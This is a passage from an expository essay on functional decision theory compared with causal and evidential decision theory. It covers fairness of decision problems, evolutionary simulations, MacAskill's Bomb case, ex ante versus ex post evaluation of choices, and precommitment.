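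Yudkowsky and Soares use the smoking lesion as an example, but if it gives an EDT agent false beliefs, as they say, it fails the requirement of accurate beliefs. The problem is then unfair to her, and FDT gets no credit for beating EDT in it. The LessWrong forum post *coherent care*, which also discusses the smoking lesion, argues that some decision problems are "wrong" in a way we miss if we treat a problem as a single moment of choice. If so, nobody can judge whether a problem is fair without knowing how the agent and people like her decide on other occasions.

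Yudkowsky and Soares describe a harder case in a footnote. Someone has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts like the copy. The FDT agent always loses this game, while CDT and EDT agents might win. The game punishes an act, as the definition allows, yet it seems plainly rigged against the FDT agent. Yudkowsky and Soares propose comparing her result with a CDT agent's result in the matching game, which punishes anyone who acts like a copy of the CDT agent. They admit they don't know how to find the matching game in general, or whether one always exists.

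Skalse's boxes are a version of the copy game, so the matching game is easy to construct by changing the name of the theory in the rules. The rules of Newcomb's problem don't mention a theory, but a causal decision theorist who feels the problem is rigged against her might ask for a reversed version, in which the predictor fills the opaque box only for people she expects to take both. In the reversed game, an FDT agent expects $991,000 from taking both boxes and $10,000 from taking one, so she takes both, as the CDT agent does. FDT agents therefore win the original game and tie in the reversed one, which is some evidence that Newcomb's problem does not simply favour their theory.

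Supporters of FDT still need an answer to Skalse's game, and the paper considers two that do not involve fairness. The first is that followers of different theories are not really facing the same problem. For each act she considers, an agent who knows that she follows X has different beliefs about the opaque box from someone who follows another theory. But the same reasoning would disqualify versions of Newcomb's problem in which agents know which theory they follow. Those agents can predict their own choices and infer what the box contains, so a one-boxer and a two-boxer also have different beliefs about it. If supporters of FDT dismissed Skalse's game for this reason, they could no longer compare winnings in those versions either.

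The other answer is that the FDT agent chooses correctly even though someone else gets more. If FDT had recommended the opaque box, its followers would have received nothing, so $1,000 was the most they could get. But the CDT agent who takes the $2,000 hasn't made a mistake either. What is rational for a person then seems to depend on which theory she already follows, and Skalse does not see how to state that idea precisely.

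This second answer resembles the causalist's excuse in Newcomb's problem that she never had the chance to get the million. The FDT agent says that nobody who reasons as she does could have had the $2,000. FDT's supporters would have to explain why missing a reward is excusable when it was logically out of reach but not when it was causally out of reach.

### Whether a prediction is a fair ground for payment

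Yudkowsky had already asked in 2010 whether it is fair for payoffs to depend on an agent's decision, including through other people's predictions of it. A causal decision theorist could define fairness more narrowly, so that a problem is fair only if every agent faces the same conditions, whatever she is disposed to do. Newcomb's problem is then unfair, because one-boxers mostly face full boxes and two-boxers mostly face empty ones. Parfit's hitchhiker is unfair too, because people who would not pay mostly stay in the desert. The narrower definition excludes the main problems where FDT does better than CDT, but it doesn't protect CDT from the version of Skalse's game built around CDT.

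People who define fairness differently disagree about what to assess. According to Schwarz, Yudkowsky and Soares judge how rational a pattern of behaviour is by how good it is for the agent. A good pattern can include an act that, by itself, leaves her worse off. Neither definition is neutral, because each assumes an answer to whether agents should choose with predictions in mind. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* includes the stronger complaint that FDT "is not playing the same game as CDT or EDT", which would make any side-by-side comparison odd.

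One possible counterexample satisfies the broader definition. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a bargaining game in which two players each name a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they named in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. One player follows updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT, and predicts the other perfectly. The other player knows this, so he can name 9, confident that she will foresee it and name 1. The post describes it as uncomfortable that the better predictor "loses" to the "dumber" agent.

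But a CDT agent with the same foresight would also settle for $1, so her loss to the opponent doesn't show that a rival theory does better. Someone in her position would do better only if, say, the opponent knew that she would never accept less than $5 and lowered his demand. An FDT agent who chooses a whole policy would commit to refusing less than $5 if she thought the opponent's demand depended on her policy. It is unclear whether it does, since he can't simulate her and reasons only in general terms about how agents like her decide. The result depends on what counts as a prediction of her decision function, and FDT has no settled account of that.

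### Hintze's ranking

Daniel Hintze's thesis, *Problem Class Dominance in Predictive Dilemmas* (2014), compares decision theories over a class of problems and predates the name FDT. Under his definition, one decision procedure dominates another if it performs well on every problem where the other does, and also on some problems where the other does badly. A procedure performs well if it gives the agent a higher expected utility before she enters the problem. Hintze argues that timeless decision theory (TDT) dominates both CDT and EDT, and that updateless decision theory (UDT) dominates TDT. FDT descends from both TDT and UDT.

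Dominance in this sense differs from causal dominance, which compares two acts in one problem. It is also demanding, since the better procedure must never do badly where the other does well. Skalse's game shows that no theory could meet this standard over all problems. If the class included the game built around updateless decision theory, CDT agents would get $2,000 in it and updateless agents $1,000, so the updateless theory would no longer dominate CDT. Hintze's ranking therefore needs a restriction much like fairness.

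The comparison also depends on measuring expected utility before the problem begins. Suppose a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, she pays the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. An updateless agent pays, while a timeless agent who has seen tails treats the result as settled and keeps the $100. The updateless agent does better by Hintze's measure, but someone who evaluates the choice after the coin has landed tails will say that the updateless agent threw away $100.

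The comparison with EDT has a further weakness. To show that a theory dominates EDT, Hintze needs a problem where EDT does badly. Supporters usually offer some version of the smoking lesion, but his thesis discusses how hard it is to formalise a modern variant of that problem.

### Topper's simulation

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper 2020) simulates populations of FDT and CDT agents to see which type spreads. In each generation, the agents play a game many times. The program then copies 1 per cent of them, choosing high earners more often, and removes 1 per cent, choosing low earners more often. It also gives 0.1 per cent of the population a new type at random. Topper left out EDT because of its "problems and unpopularity", so the results compare FDT only with CDT.

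The first game is a prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate, they get 7 each, and if both defect, they get 4 each. If only one defects, she gets 10 and the other gets 1. The population starts with equal numbers of Defectors (who stand in for CDT agents), Cooperators (who always cooperate) and FDT agents. Before choosing, each player receives a signal that identifies her opponent's type correctly 90 per cent of the time.

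Topper programmed the FDT agents to assume that any two of them who receive the same signal will make the same choice. When an FDT agent's signal indicates another FDT agent, she therefore compares a world where both of them cooperate on that signal with a world where both defect on it. If she defects on the other two signals, cooperating is worth 6.16 and defecting 4.30, so she cooperates. She defects against everyone else, including opponents who look like Cooperators. Topper's formulas give these expected payoffs for the first generation:

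| Type | Against Defectors | Against Cooperators | Against FDT agents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defector (CDT) | 4 | 10 | 4.30 | 6.1 |
| Cooperator | 1 | 7 | 1.30 | 3.1 |
| FDT | 3.85 | 9.85 | 6.70 | 6.8 |

FDT agents do slightly worse than Defectors against the other two types because they sometimes cooperate by mistake, but they make up for it when they meet other FDT agents. In a population of 10,000, FDT agents eventually took over. They also did well in six runs with random payoffs.

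FDT agents needed a fairly reliable signal to take over. When it was right 60 per cent of the time or less, they never cooperated and spread no faster than Defectors. At about 65 per cent, they eventually took over. They also overcame a CDT majority of about nine to one, but only when mutation was switched on. Mutation gives agents random types, so it moves a lopsided population towards equal shares whatever the payoffs are. According to Topper, the FDT agents began cooperating only when the two groups were about equal in size.

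This game is not fair by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, because the signal depends on a player's type rather than her act. A Defector who decided to cooperate once would still look like a Defector, and FDT agents would still usually defect against her. FDT agents earn more partly because other players can recognise which theory they follow.

The simulation also leaves out impostors, a fourth type that would always defect but give off the same signal as an FDT agent. An impostor would earn 9.4 against FDT agents, who earn only 6.7 against each other. As impostors spread, the signal would become less informative, and FDT agents would eventually stop cooperating. Topper argues that people do reveal something of their intentions, since otherwise reading faces would be useless in poker. That makes the signal plausible, but poker players also give false signals when they bluff.

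The second game is the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which avoids this objection because the predictor predicts the agent's act. Let *H* be the large reward, *L* the small one, and *p* the predictor's accuracy. An agent who would take only the large reward on seeing both boxes full expects *pH* + (1 − *p*)*L*, since she takes the small reward when the predictor wrongly leaves the other box empty. An agent who would take both expects (1 − *p*)(*H* + *L*) + *pL*. With *H* = 10,000, *L* = 1,000 and *p* = 0.99, the first agent expects 9,910 and the second expects 1,100. FDT agents took over so quickly that even starting with only CDT agents made no difference after 200 generations.

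One-boxing does better whenever *H*/*L* is greater than *p*/(2*p* − 1). If the predictor is right 60 per cent of the time, the large reward must be more than three times the small one. FDT agents quickly took over in three of six runs with random rewards and accuracies. The lowest accuracy among those three was 68.9 per cent.

This result follows from the algebra alone. Topper's FDT agents choose whichever of the two formulas gives the higher number, while the CDT agents always receive the second, so FDT agents can never have a lower expected payoff. The simulation shows how fast the difference spreads, but it cannot show that an FDT agent should use the first formula. That depends on whether the predictor's forecast tracks her decision function. The programmer has already settled this in the simulation, but a real agent would have to find it out for herself.

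Topper hoped that if agents who leave the small reward behind spread through the population, this would demonstrate the advantage FDT's supporters claim. Such a spread shows that the disposition to leave the reward is beneficial, but MacAskill accepts this without accepting that the act is rational.

In the last game, each player guesses a number from 0 to 100 and earns more the closer it is to two-thirds of the average guess. The population starts with equal numbers of CDT agents, FDT agents and agents who guess at random. Topper programmed the FDT agents to account for everyone's guesses, including those of other FDT agents. The CDT agents ignore other CDT agents when they estimate the average. In the first round, CDT agents guess 23.68 and FDT agents guess 21.05, which is two-thirds of the average. The population settles at about 78 per cent FDT and 22 per cent CDT.

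Topper concedes that the CDT agents' behaviour is "perhaps rather shallow". CDT does not require an agent to ignore people who think like her. It implies only that her guess does not cause theirs, and she can still form accurate beliefs about what they will guess. If the CDT agents did so, both groups would guess 20 in the first round, exactly two-thirds of the average, and earn the same.

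## Judging a choice before or after the facts are known

Supporters of FDT usually measure success *ex ante*, by the expected value of a policy before the agent has learned anything about her situation. Critics usually measure it *ex post*, by the value of an act given what she knows when she acts. The two measures favour the same behaviour in most situations. They conflict in the problems where FDT and its rivals recommend different acts, so each side can truthfully claim that its own agents do better by its own measure.

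### Two values for the same choice

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the 99 per cent accurate predictor fills the large box only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing it full. Assume that anyone who finds the large box empty takes the $1,000. Before the predictor acts, a policy of leaving the $1,000 beside a full box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. A policy of taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares misprint one term of the second sum as "$110,00". It should be $10,010.)

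Now the agent looks and sees a full box. Taking both boxes brings $1,001,000 and taking one brings $1,000,000, so taking both gains her $1,000. Judged before she looks, the same behaviour costs her $979,010 on average.

The conflict comes from the predictor, as the formula for the ex ante value of a policy π makes clear:

$$V(\pi) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid \pi)\; E[u \mid o, \pi]$$

Here *o* is something the agent might observe, *P(o | π)* is the chance that she observes it if π is her policy, and the last term is her expected utility if she does. Usually, what she would do after one observation doesn't affect her chance of making that observation or her payoff after any other, so she can maximise the sum by choosing the best act for each observation separately, which is the ex post rule. In the transparent problem, taking both boxes adds $1,000 to the payoff after "full" but lowers the chance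 of seeing "full" from 99 to 1 per cent.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz doubts that FDT agents do better than CDT agents. He points out that someone who sees a million dollars in the box gets more by following CDT, so which theory does better depends on how one measures success.

### Bomb

The main counterexample in MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* has an ex post loss far worse than $1,000. An agent faces two open boxes, Left and Right, and must take one. Left holds a bomb that will go off if she takes the box, burning her slowly to death. Right is empty and costs $100 to take.

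A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of the agent to see which box she would take. If the predictor expected her to take Right, he put a bomb in Left. If he expected her to take Left, he put nothing there. He errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. He also left a note saying that he predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. The agent has a happy life. She is the last person in the universe and knows that nobody will ever predict her actions again, so she can't benefit from setting an example or building a reputation.

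CDT and EDT agents pay the $100 and live. According to MacAskill, an FDT agent takes Left, knowing that she will burn. She reasons that if her function returned "Left", the simulation would have returned it too, and the Left box would have been empty and free.

Suppose burning to death is as bad for her as losing *B* dollars. If her policy is to take Left even when she sees a bomb, she encounters one only when the predictor errs, so her expected loss is *B* × 10⁻²⁴. If her policy is to take Right, she loses $100 almost every time. Left is better ex ante as long as *B* is less than $100 ÷ 10⁻²⁴, or 10²⁶ dollars, which is roughly a trillion times the world's annual economic output. If death is as bad as losing $1,000,000, as in the hitchhiker problem, the policy of taking Left has an expected cost of a billionth of a billionth of a dollar.

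An FDT agent who thought burning was worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars would take Right. But she would also have to refuse $100 to do anything that added a one-in-a-trillion-trillion risk of burning, and hardly anyone behaves that way.

MacAskill objects that taking Left violates Guaranteed Payoffs, his principle that an agent who is certain of her situation and of the outcome of each act must choose the best act. He argues that expected utility is a way of dealing with uncertainty, and here there is none. Someone might object that nobody should be completely certain of an empirical fact. He replies that an agent is certain of whatever counts as her evidence, and that one could write a similar principle for near-certainty.

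### What the simulated agent sees

In a comment on MacAskill's essay, Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, asked whether the simulated agent sees a bomb, a detail missing from the story.

Suppose the simulated agent sees an empty Left box. She takes it because it is free, and the predictor leaves the real box empty unless she makes a mistake. What the real agent would do on seeing a bomb doesn't affect the prediction, so an updateless agent who sees one pays the $100 like everyone else. The theories disagree about Bomb only if the simulated agent sees a bomb too.

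In that case, an agent who sees a bomb cannot tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. Someone who cares only about herself might reason that she will vanish whatever she picks if she is the simulation, and will burn if she is real and takes Left, so she should take Right. Wei Dai concedes that updateless decision theory cannot give her this answer. It ranks whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me", so it makes an agent care about her copies. He thinks this is acceptable in a machine but a problem for advice to humans, who plausibly are selfish in this way. Another commenter answers that even a selfish person would want to bind herself to Left before opening her eyes. Wei Dai replies that she could still say she had made no such commitment.

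His question also raises a problem for Guaranteed Payoffs. MacAskill stipulates that the agent is certain of what each box would do to her. An accurate simulation of her would be just as certain but wrong, because no real bomb threatens it. MacAskill could avoid this problem by imagining a predictor who works out the agent's choice without creating anything that has beliefs.

### A bet at two to one

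A MIRI staff member who had edited *Cheating Death in Damascus* answered MacAskill with a hypothetical bet. A good predictor offers an agent a bet on a fair coin toss, staking $2 against her $1. If she calls the toss correctly, she can demand her winnings or waive them. If she calls it wrongly, she can pay or back out. The predictor honours her demand only if he predicts that she would have paid after losing. The bet has no other effect on her life. She calls heads and the coin lands tails, so she must choose whether to pay.

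Once she has lost, she knows that paying costs her $1 and backing out costs nothing, so Guaranteed Payoffs requires her to back out. But an agent who predictably backs out after losing can never collect when she wins, so the bet is worth nothing to her. An agent who pays when she loses has an expected gain of 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50.

| Problem | Ex ante: FDT agent's policy | Ex ante: alternative | Ex post: FDT agent's act | Ex post: alternative |
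|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent boxes, seen full | $990,010 | $11,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Bomb, seen in Left | −*B* × 10⁻²⁴ | about −$100 | −*B* | −$100 |
| Coin bet, after losing | $0.50 | $0 | −$1 | $0 |

The staff member thinks Bomb looks bad for FDT only because MacAskill describes the one case in a trillion trillion where the policy fails, and ignores all the cases where it saves $100. The staff member compares MacAskill to someone who sees the victims of an air crash and says "what morons, choosing to get on a plane that would crash!"

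The bet shows a drawback of Guaranteed Payoffs but does not refute the principle, because MacAskill can accept that drawback. He already holds that a disposition can be good to have while the act it produces is irrational, and he can say this about paying a lost bet.

The comparison with the air crash is weaker because the passengers chose to fly before they knew about the crash, whereas the agent in Bomb still has a choice after she reads the note. She is more like someone who learns at the gate that this plane will crash, and boards it because people with her policy nearly always land safely. A supporter of FDT can say that the predictor would have detected a willingness to turn back at the gate, so the agent could not have had both that willingness and the safe flights. This is a real difference from ordinary air travel, but it is also the point in dispute, so the comparison cannot settle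 it. The staff member admits that the step from considering only the effects of one's act to considering everything needs justification, and that the case for it has been less compelling than it could be.

Another commenter suspects that Bomb relies on a common bias. Most people would refuse to press a button that paid $100 and carried a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of burning to death, although that choice has nothing to do with FDT. The commenter suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and perhaps making the predictor less accurate. With a 1 per cent error rate, a policy of taking Left costs $10 on average and a policy of taking Right costs about $99. An agent who sees the fine waiting in Left would still lose $900 more by taking Left than by taking Right. Losing $900 sounds less monstrous than burning to death, so the horror of burning probably explains some of Bomb's force.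 It can't explain all of it, because anyone who judges the choice after the facts are known will still object to the $900 loss.

### Where a decision problem starts

In his comments on MacAskill's essay, Abram Demski defends the ex ante standard. He thinks nobody should state a decision problem without having in mind a way of putting agents into it, and that we should then judge agents by how they do across everything that might happen to them. At the predictor error rate MacAskill gives for Bomb, an FDT agent almost never sees a bomb. If eight billion such agents each faced the predictor once a second, one of them would see a bomb about every four million years. Demski compares objecting to that one case to objecting to a good gamble because it lost.

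If MacAskill had left out the predictor and said only that Left would kill the agent and Right would cost her $100, an FDT agent would take Right too. CDT and EDT agents treat this shorter problem as the same as the original. Demski says it is radically different for an FDT agent, because her choice now has no connection with how the bomb got there.

This defence requires a starting point from which to judge the agent, and it is hard to decide which one to use. The MIRI staff member says that an FDT agent does well from the "natural" starting point, but she may not do well from every other one. A puzzle specifies the starting point and the probabilities. A real person who came across two boxes and a note would have to estimate how she might have got there, and the ex ante value of each policy would depend on her estimate. MacAskill makes a related complaint. He does not find it compelling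 to judge an agent by how she does in worlds other than her own, and he says that CDT and EDT could also do well by that test if one picked the right worlds.

On the ex post view, an agent should make the best of the situation she is actually in. Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, describes standard decision theory as privileging the perspective of the present, meaning the time of decision. The theory's defenders think it should, because that is the only time the agent can act. Schwarz argues that someone facing a bad situation cannot choose never to have got into it, so the fact that another sort of person would have avoided it gives her no reason to act like that person.

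Several commenters thought Parfit's hitchhiker refuted Guaranteed Payoffs, since the woman at the cash machine is certain that paying will only cost her money. Many people believe that she should pay and that the agent in Bomb should take Right. The ex post standard favours taking Right, but it also favours keeping the money. The ex ante standard favours paying, and it favours taking Left unless burning is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. If burning is not that bad, neither standard supports both beliefs, and anyone who wants to keep them has to find some other relevant difference between the two cases.

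### Testing acts or testing theories

In *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018), Preston Greene treats the disagreement as one about experiments. Greene compares a decision theorist to a pharmacist who tests a drug by changing one thing, holding other influences fixed, and recording the effect. A decision theorist can do this in thought, but has to choose whether to vary the act or the theory the agent follows.

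Greene uses James Joyce's version of Newcomb's problem. On Monday a psychologist offers the agent a thousand-dollar bill. He tells her that last Friday he deposited $1,000,000 in her bank account if he predicted that she would refuse the bill. To test acts, an experimenter holds fixed everything the acts cannot affect, including Friday's deposit. Accepting the bill then makes everyone $1,000 richer, whether or not the psychologist first reveals what he deposited. To test theories, the experimenter compares people who follow different theories and lets the psychologist predict each of them. The followers of theories that recommend refusing mostly get the million, even when he reveals the deposit first.

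Greene prefers to test theories by asking who tends to do best when everyone has the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck. He thinks those people should count as the most rational, because he finds it odd that rationality could still hold someone back under these conditions. In his view, someone who cares only about the effects of acts should accept that rational agents end up poorer, and stop saying that the predictor rewards irrationality.

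In Bomb, a test of acts puts a bomb in everyone's Left box, so taking Left kills them and taking Right costs them $100. A test of theories compares people who take Left and almost never see a bomb with people who take Right and keep paying $100. Greene's distinction between the tests explains how both sides can be right about the results. He prefers the test of theories because averaging over many trials removes luck from the evaluation. That reason is less persuasive in Bomb, because the agent reading the note has already had the bad luck.

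Most philosophers who write about Newcomb's problem still assess the rationality of acts. *Newcomb's Problem*, a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, reports that most contributors to the volume containing Greene's paper hold that rationality applies first to choices. Greene and Chrisoula Andreou are among those who explore applying rationality to dispositions instead. Andreou asks whether a person can ever rationally choose an option she is certain is the worst available.

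### Procreation

Schwarz describes a case in which the policy FDT favours looks bad for a different reason. A woman is deciding whether to have children and knows they would make her life miserable. She has reason to believe her father once faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, there is a significant chance she would not exist. She values existing very highly, even if she is miserable, so an FDT agent in her position has children.

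Suppose she values a childless life at 100, a life with children at 40, and not existing at 0. She thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that she would not exist if FDT recommended having no children. Under FDT, having no children is then worth 0.3 × 100 = 30, and having children is worth 40. But she does exist, so not having children would give her 100 rather than 40.

This case resembles Bomb but involves no prediction. The father did not consider what his daughter would do, and he would have made the same choice if she had grown up to follow CDT. Schwarz uses the case to show that FDT agents consider more than the consequences of their own dispositions. An engineer who wanted one particular agent to prosper would design her to leave the $1,000 behind in the transparent problem, because the predictor would respond to that disposition. But the engineer would design the daughter to decline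 to have children, because her disposition did not affect her father's choice.

Schwarz concludes that FDT agents have much worse lives than CDT agents in this case. That holds if we compare two daughters whose fathers both followed FDT. If the CDT agent's father had followed CDT, he would not have had children, and she would not exist. So the CDT agent does better only because someone in her family followed the other theory. To decide which family does better, we would have to compare a miserable life with no life at all, and measuring the utility achieved gives no way to score a person who never exists.

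### Choosing policies without FDT

The ex ante standard counts against ordinary CDT and EDT, whose followers take both transparent boxes. But FDT is not the only theory that can meet it, because CDT and EDT can also be applied to policies instead of acts. A policy-choosing EDT agent adopts the policy that would have been the best news before she observed anything. She leaves the $1,000 behind, and in Bomb she takes Left. A policy-choosing CDT agent adopts the policy that would have had the best effects if she had adopted it at some earlier time. She makes the same choices if that time was before the predictor studied her.

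The result for the CDT agent, however, depends on which earlier time she picks. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, describe a predictor who bases the prediction on the agent's genes. At any time after her birth, deciding to be a one-boxer would have no effect on the prediction, so she still takes both boxes. She takes one box only if she imagines choosing her genes before she was born. An EDT agent who chooses a policy takes one box whichever time she picks.

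Philosophers had proposed theories of this kind before FDT. David Gauthier held in 1986 that a disposition to choose is rational if and only if the person who has it can expect at least as much utility as any other disposition would have brought her. Greene also discusses Christopher Meacham's "cohesive" decision theory of 2010. Meacham thought we have some reason to favour one theory over another if we expect its followers to be generally richer. Cooper and colleagues cite both Gauthier and Meacham for the idea of evaluating an act by what the agent would have wanted to commit to earlier. Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory, which Schwarz regards as a close relative of FDT, seems to be of this kind too.

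An agent who reasons about dispositions does not have to imagine that a function gives an output it cannot give. Schwarz wonders why Yudkowsky and Soares did not use a supposition such as "I am the kind of agent who chooses *A* in this problem". Agents of that kind are possible, so the supposition is not contradictory. It leads to the same choices as FDT in the transparent problem and in Bomb, but not in Procreation, because the father would have made the same decision even if his daughter had been a different kind of agent.

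The cases that test what is distinctive in FDT are those where someone else reasons as the agent does but does not respond to her disposition. In one such case, Procreation, FDT looks worse than its dispositional rivals. In another, the agent's twin is deciding at the same moment in another room, and FDT agents gain from treating the two choices as one.

Schwarz suggests keeping CDT and changing what the agent wants. To succeed in a world like ours, he would design an agent who follows CDT and cares what happens to other people. This agent would still take both boxes in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise.

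### The chance of being a simulation

Another proposal keeps CDT and the agent's desires but changes her beliefs about who she is. Neal's argument about conscious simulations was an example, and Cooper and colleagues ask how far the idea can be extended. Suppose a CDT agent facing the original Newcomb's problem thinks she is equally likely to be the real agent or the predictor's simulation. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to fill the real box, a gain of $1,000,000. If she is real, taking one box loses $1,000. On average, one-boxing gains 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, so she takes one box. This reasoning requires her to care about the money the real agent receives even if she is the simulation.

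With a less accurate predictor, it is hard to say how likely the agent is to be the simulation. Suppose the predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails he simulates the agent and follows the result, and on heads he decides at random whether to fill the box, so he is right 75 per cent of the time. Some philosophers would put the chance that she is the simulation at a quarter, because the coin lands tails half the time and she is then equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent. Others would put it at a third, because on average one in three agents in her position is a simulation. A CDT agent one-boxes on either figure.

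To generalise this, Cooper and colleagues describe each predictor or twin by a dependence function, which takes the probability that the agent acts in a certain way and gives the probability that the other party does. In one example, the other party behaves as if simulating the agent three times and copying the majority choice with probability 5/6. The other party makes this choice twice, so there are six simulations, and the agent should think there is a one-in-seven chance that she is the agent herself rather than a simulation. She need not believe that anyone literally runs a simulation. Cooper and colleagues suggest that she might identify with anything she expects to act exactly as she does.

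They prove that suitable beliefs exist in every such problem if the dependence functions are differentiable, which roughly means that the functions have no jumps or sharp corners. With those beliefs, a CDT agent who has the ex ante optimal policy sees no reason to depart from it. A critic of FDT could therefore accept the ex ante standard for a wide range of problems and remain a causal decision theorist.

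However, the agent may also see no reason to depart from a worse policy. The proof shows only that she sees no reason to change a policy when no small change in its probabilities would raise its ex ante value. Two policies meet this condition in the version of Bomb where the simulation sees a bomb. Suppose the agent is disposed to take Left. The simulation always sees a bomb and the real agent almost never does, so on seeing one she should be nearly certain that she is the simulation, as a commenter on MacAskill's essay pointed out. Taking Left then causes the real box to be empty. But if she is disposed to take Right, the real agent nearly always sees a bomb too, so she has about a 50 per cent chance of being real and will not risk burning to save $100. A CDT agent who starts out disposed to take Right will therefore stay that way, whereas an FDT agent compares the two policies directly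 and takes Left.

A CDT agent may also need strange beliefs to reach the ex ante optimal policy. If identical twins wear differently coloured shoes, each can tell which twin she is by looking down. Yet to reach that policy, a twin who follows CDT may have to give some credence to being the other twin.

Cooper and colleagues prove that the approach sometimes fails when the dependence function jumps. The function would jump if, for instance, a predictor filled the box only for people who were completely certain to take it alone, and treated someone who would do so 99.9 per cent of the time as a two-boxer. In at least one problem with a jump, a CDT agent would not accept the ex ante optimal policy under any reasonable set of beliefs about who she is. "Reasonable" here means that she gives some credence to being each exact copy of herself that might exist, and none to being in a situation that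 cannot occur.

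## Precommitment and the wish to change one's own decision rule

A causal decision theorist who expects to meet Newcomb's predictor next week would want to change her decision rule before then. She would pay now to make herself take one box, although she thinks taking one box next week will be a mistake. Supporters of FDT draw two arguments from this. One is that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is rational to act as if bound, without paying for the binding. The other is that a correct theory of rational choice should endorse its own use, and CDT does not.

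### Acting as if bound

With a 99 per cent accurate predictor, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000. A CDT agent should therefore be willing to pay up to $979,000 for a contract that forces her to take one box, provided she can sign it before the predictor studies her. Yudkowsky and Soares write that "for practical purposes, it is the action itself that matters," and argue that if signing is rational, so is predictably behaving as though she had signed.

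Precommitting by contract has drawbacks besides the price. Someone has to foresee the problem, draw up the contract and enforce it, and a contract can't help an agent who learns of the predictor only after being studied. An FDT agent does what the contract would have made her do, so she needs neither the contract nor advance warning.

Even when it is rational to bind oneself to an action, it does not always follow that someone who hasn't done so should act as if bound. It is rational to insure a house before a fire, but a homeowner who failed to do so gains nothing afterwards by behaving as though she had. A supporter of FDT can answer that an insurer pays only if the homeowner bought a policy, whereas Newcomb's predictor fills the box for anyone he expects to take it alone, whether or not they have bound themselves to do so. The argument therefore applies only to agents who predictably act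 as if bound. A CDT agent agrees that she benefits from being predictable in this way, but denies that taking one box after the predictor has left helps make her so.

She might also blame her losses on the lack of a contract instead of on her theory. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne defended standard decision theory this way in 2004, in cases where a series of choices ends in disaster. They held that a decision rule is not at fault if it brings disaster only to agents who cannot bind themselves. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, shows that this principle has surprising implications for other debates, and suggests rejecting it. The principle would excuse CDT in Newcomb's problem, because a CDT agent who could sign a contract in time would probably get her million.

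### What the two contracts show

Yudkowsky also paired the one-boxing contract with a contract not to smoke. A CDT agent would sign the one-boxing contract before the prediction but refuse the contract not to smoke.

This pair of examples is a reply to Gibbard and Harper, who argued that a rational agent cannot consistently take one box and smoke, because the two problems have the same structure. In each, whether she gets $1,000,000 depends on something her act cannot affect, and she then decides whether to take a sure $1,000. The contracts show a difference that this description omits, which is that if the agent changes her disposition early enough, the change affects the prediction but not the lesion.

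The contract test also helps with an objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. MacAskill imagines a physical process, S, that gives some people a tendency to one-box and also puts money in their opaque boxes. An FDT agent treats S like a lesion and takes both boxes. He then imagines a person who looks at S and fills the box for anyone whom S inclines to one-box. MacAskill expects FDT to switch to one-boxing in this case, and he asks why it should matter that an agent has joined the causal chain. It doesn't matter under the contract test, because signing a contract doesn't change S and so doesn't change what the onlooker does. A supporter of FDT can therefore recommend taking both boxes in both cases, but she then has to accept that FDT two-boxes against some people who predict better than chance.

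However, the contracts do not settle the main dispute, because a CDT agent refuses both once the predictor has studied her. FDT's supporters need to show that the difference between predictors and lesions still matters at that point, and her earlier willingness to sign does not help them show this.

### What a CDT agent would change herself into

A CDT agent who could edit her own mind might change her decision rule once instead of buying a contract for each predictor. Soares (2014) claims in *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* that any sufficiently powerful intelligence built to use CDT would soon change its rule. Soares and Fallenstein argue that it would not end up following FDT.

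A CDT agent can want to change her own decision rule because of how CDT treats time. According to *Causal decision theories*, an article on the reference site Arbital, the agent imagines the universe as it will be at the moment she acts, changes only her physical act, and runs the laws of physics forward. What she treats as settled therefore changes over time. On Monday she cares about everything her choices can affect, including a prediction due on Tuesday. By Friday she will treat that prediction as settled. She can foresee this on Monday, and by Monday's standard her Friday self will choose badly, so she would like her Friday self to keep judging acts from Monday's position. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a CDT agent who rewrites herself would make herself choose, from then on, whatever causal reasoning at the time of the rewrite would have recommended.

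Suppose an agent who follows causal decision theory rewrites her decision rule on Wednesday and will face two separate Newcomb problems on Friday, each with a 99 per cent accurate predictor. One predictor scanned her brain on Tuesday, and the other will scan it on Thursday. Her rewrite cannot affect Tuesday's scan, so she chooses a rule that takes both boxes in that problem. Because the rewrite will affect Thursday's scan, she has the rule take only one box in the other problem.

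| Agent | Tuesday's scan | Thursday's scan | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT agent who never changes | both boxes: $11,000 | both boxes: $11,000 | $22,000 |
| CDT agent's successor | both boxes: $11,000 | one box: $990,000 | $1,001,000 |
| FDT agent | one box: $990,000 | one box: $990,000 | $1,980,000 |

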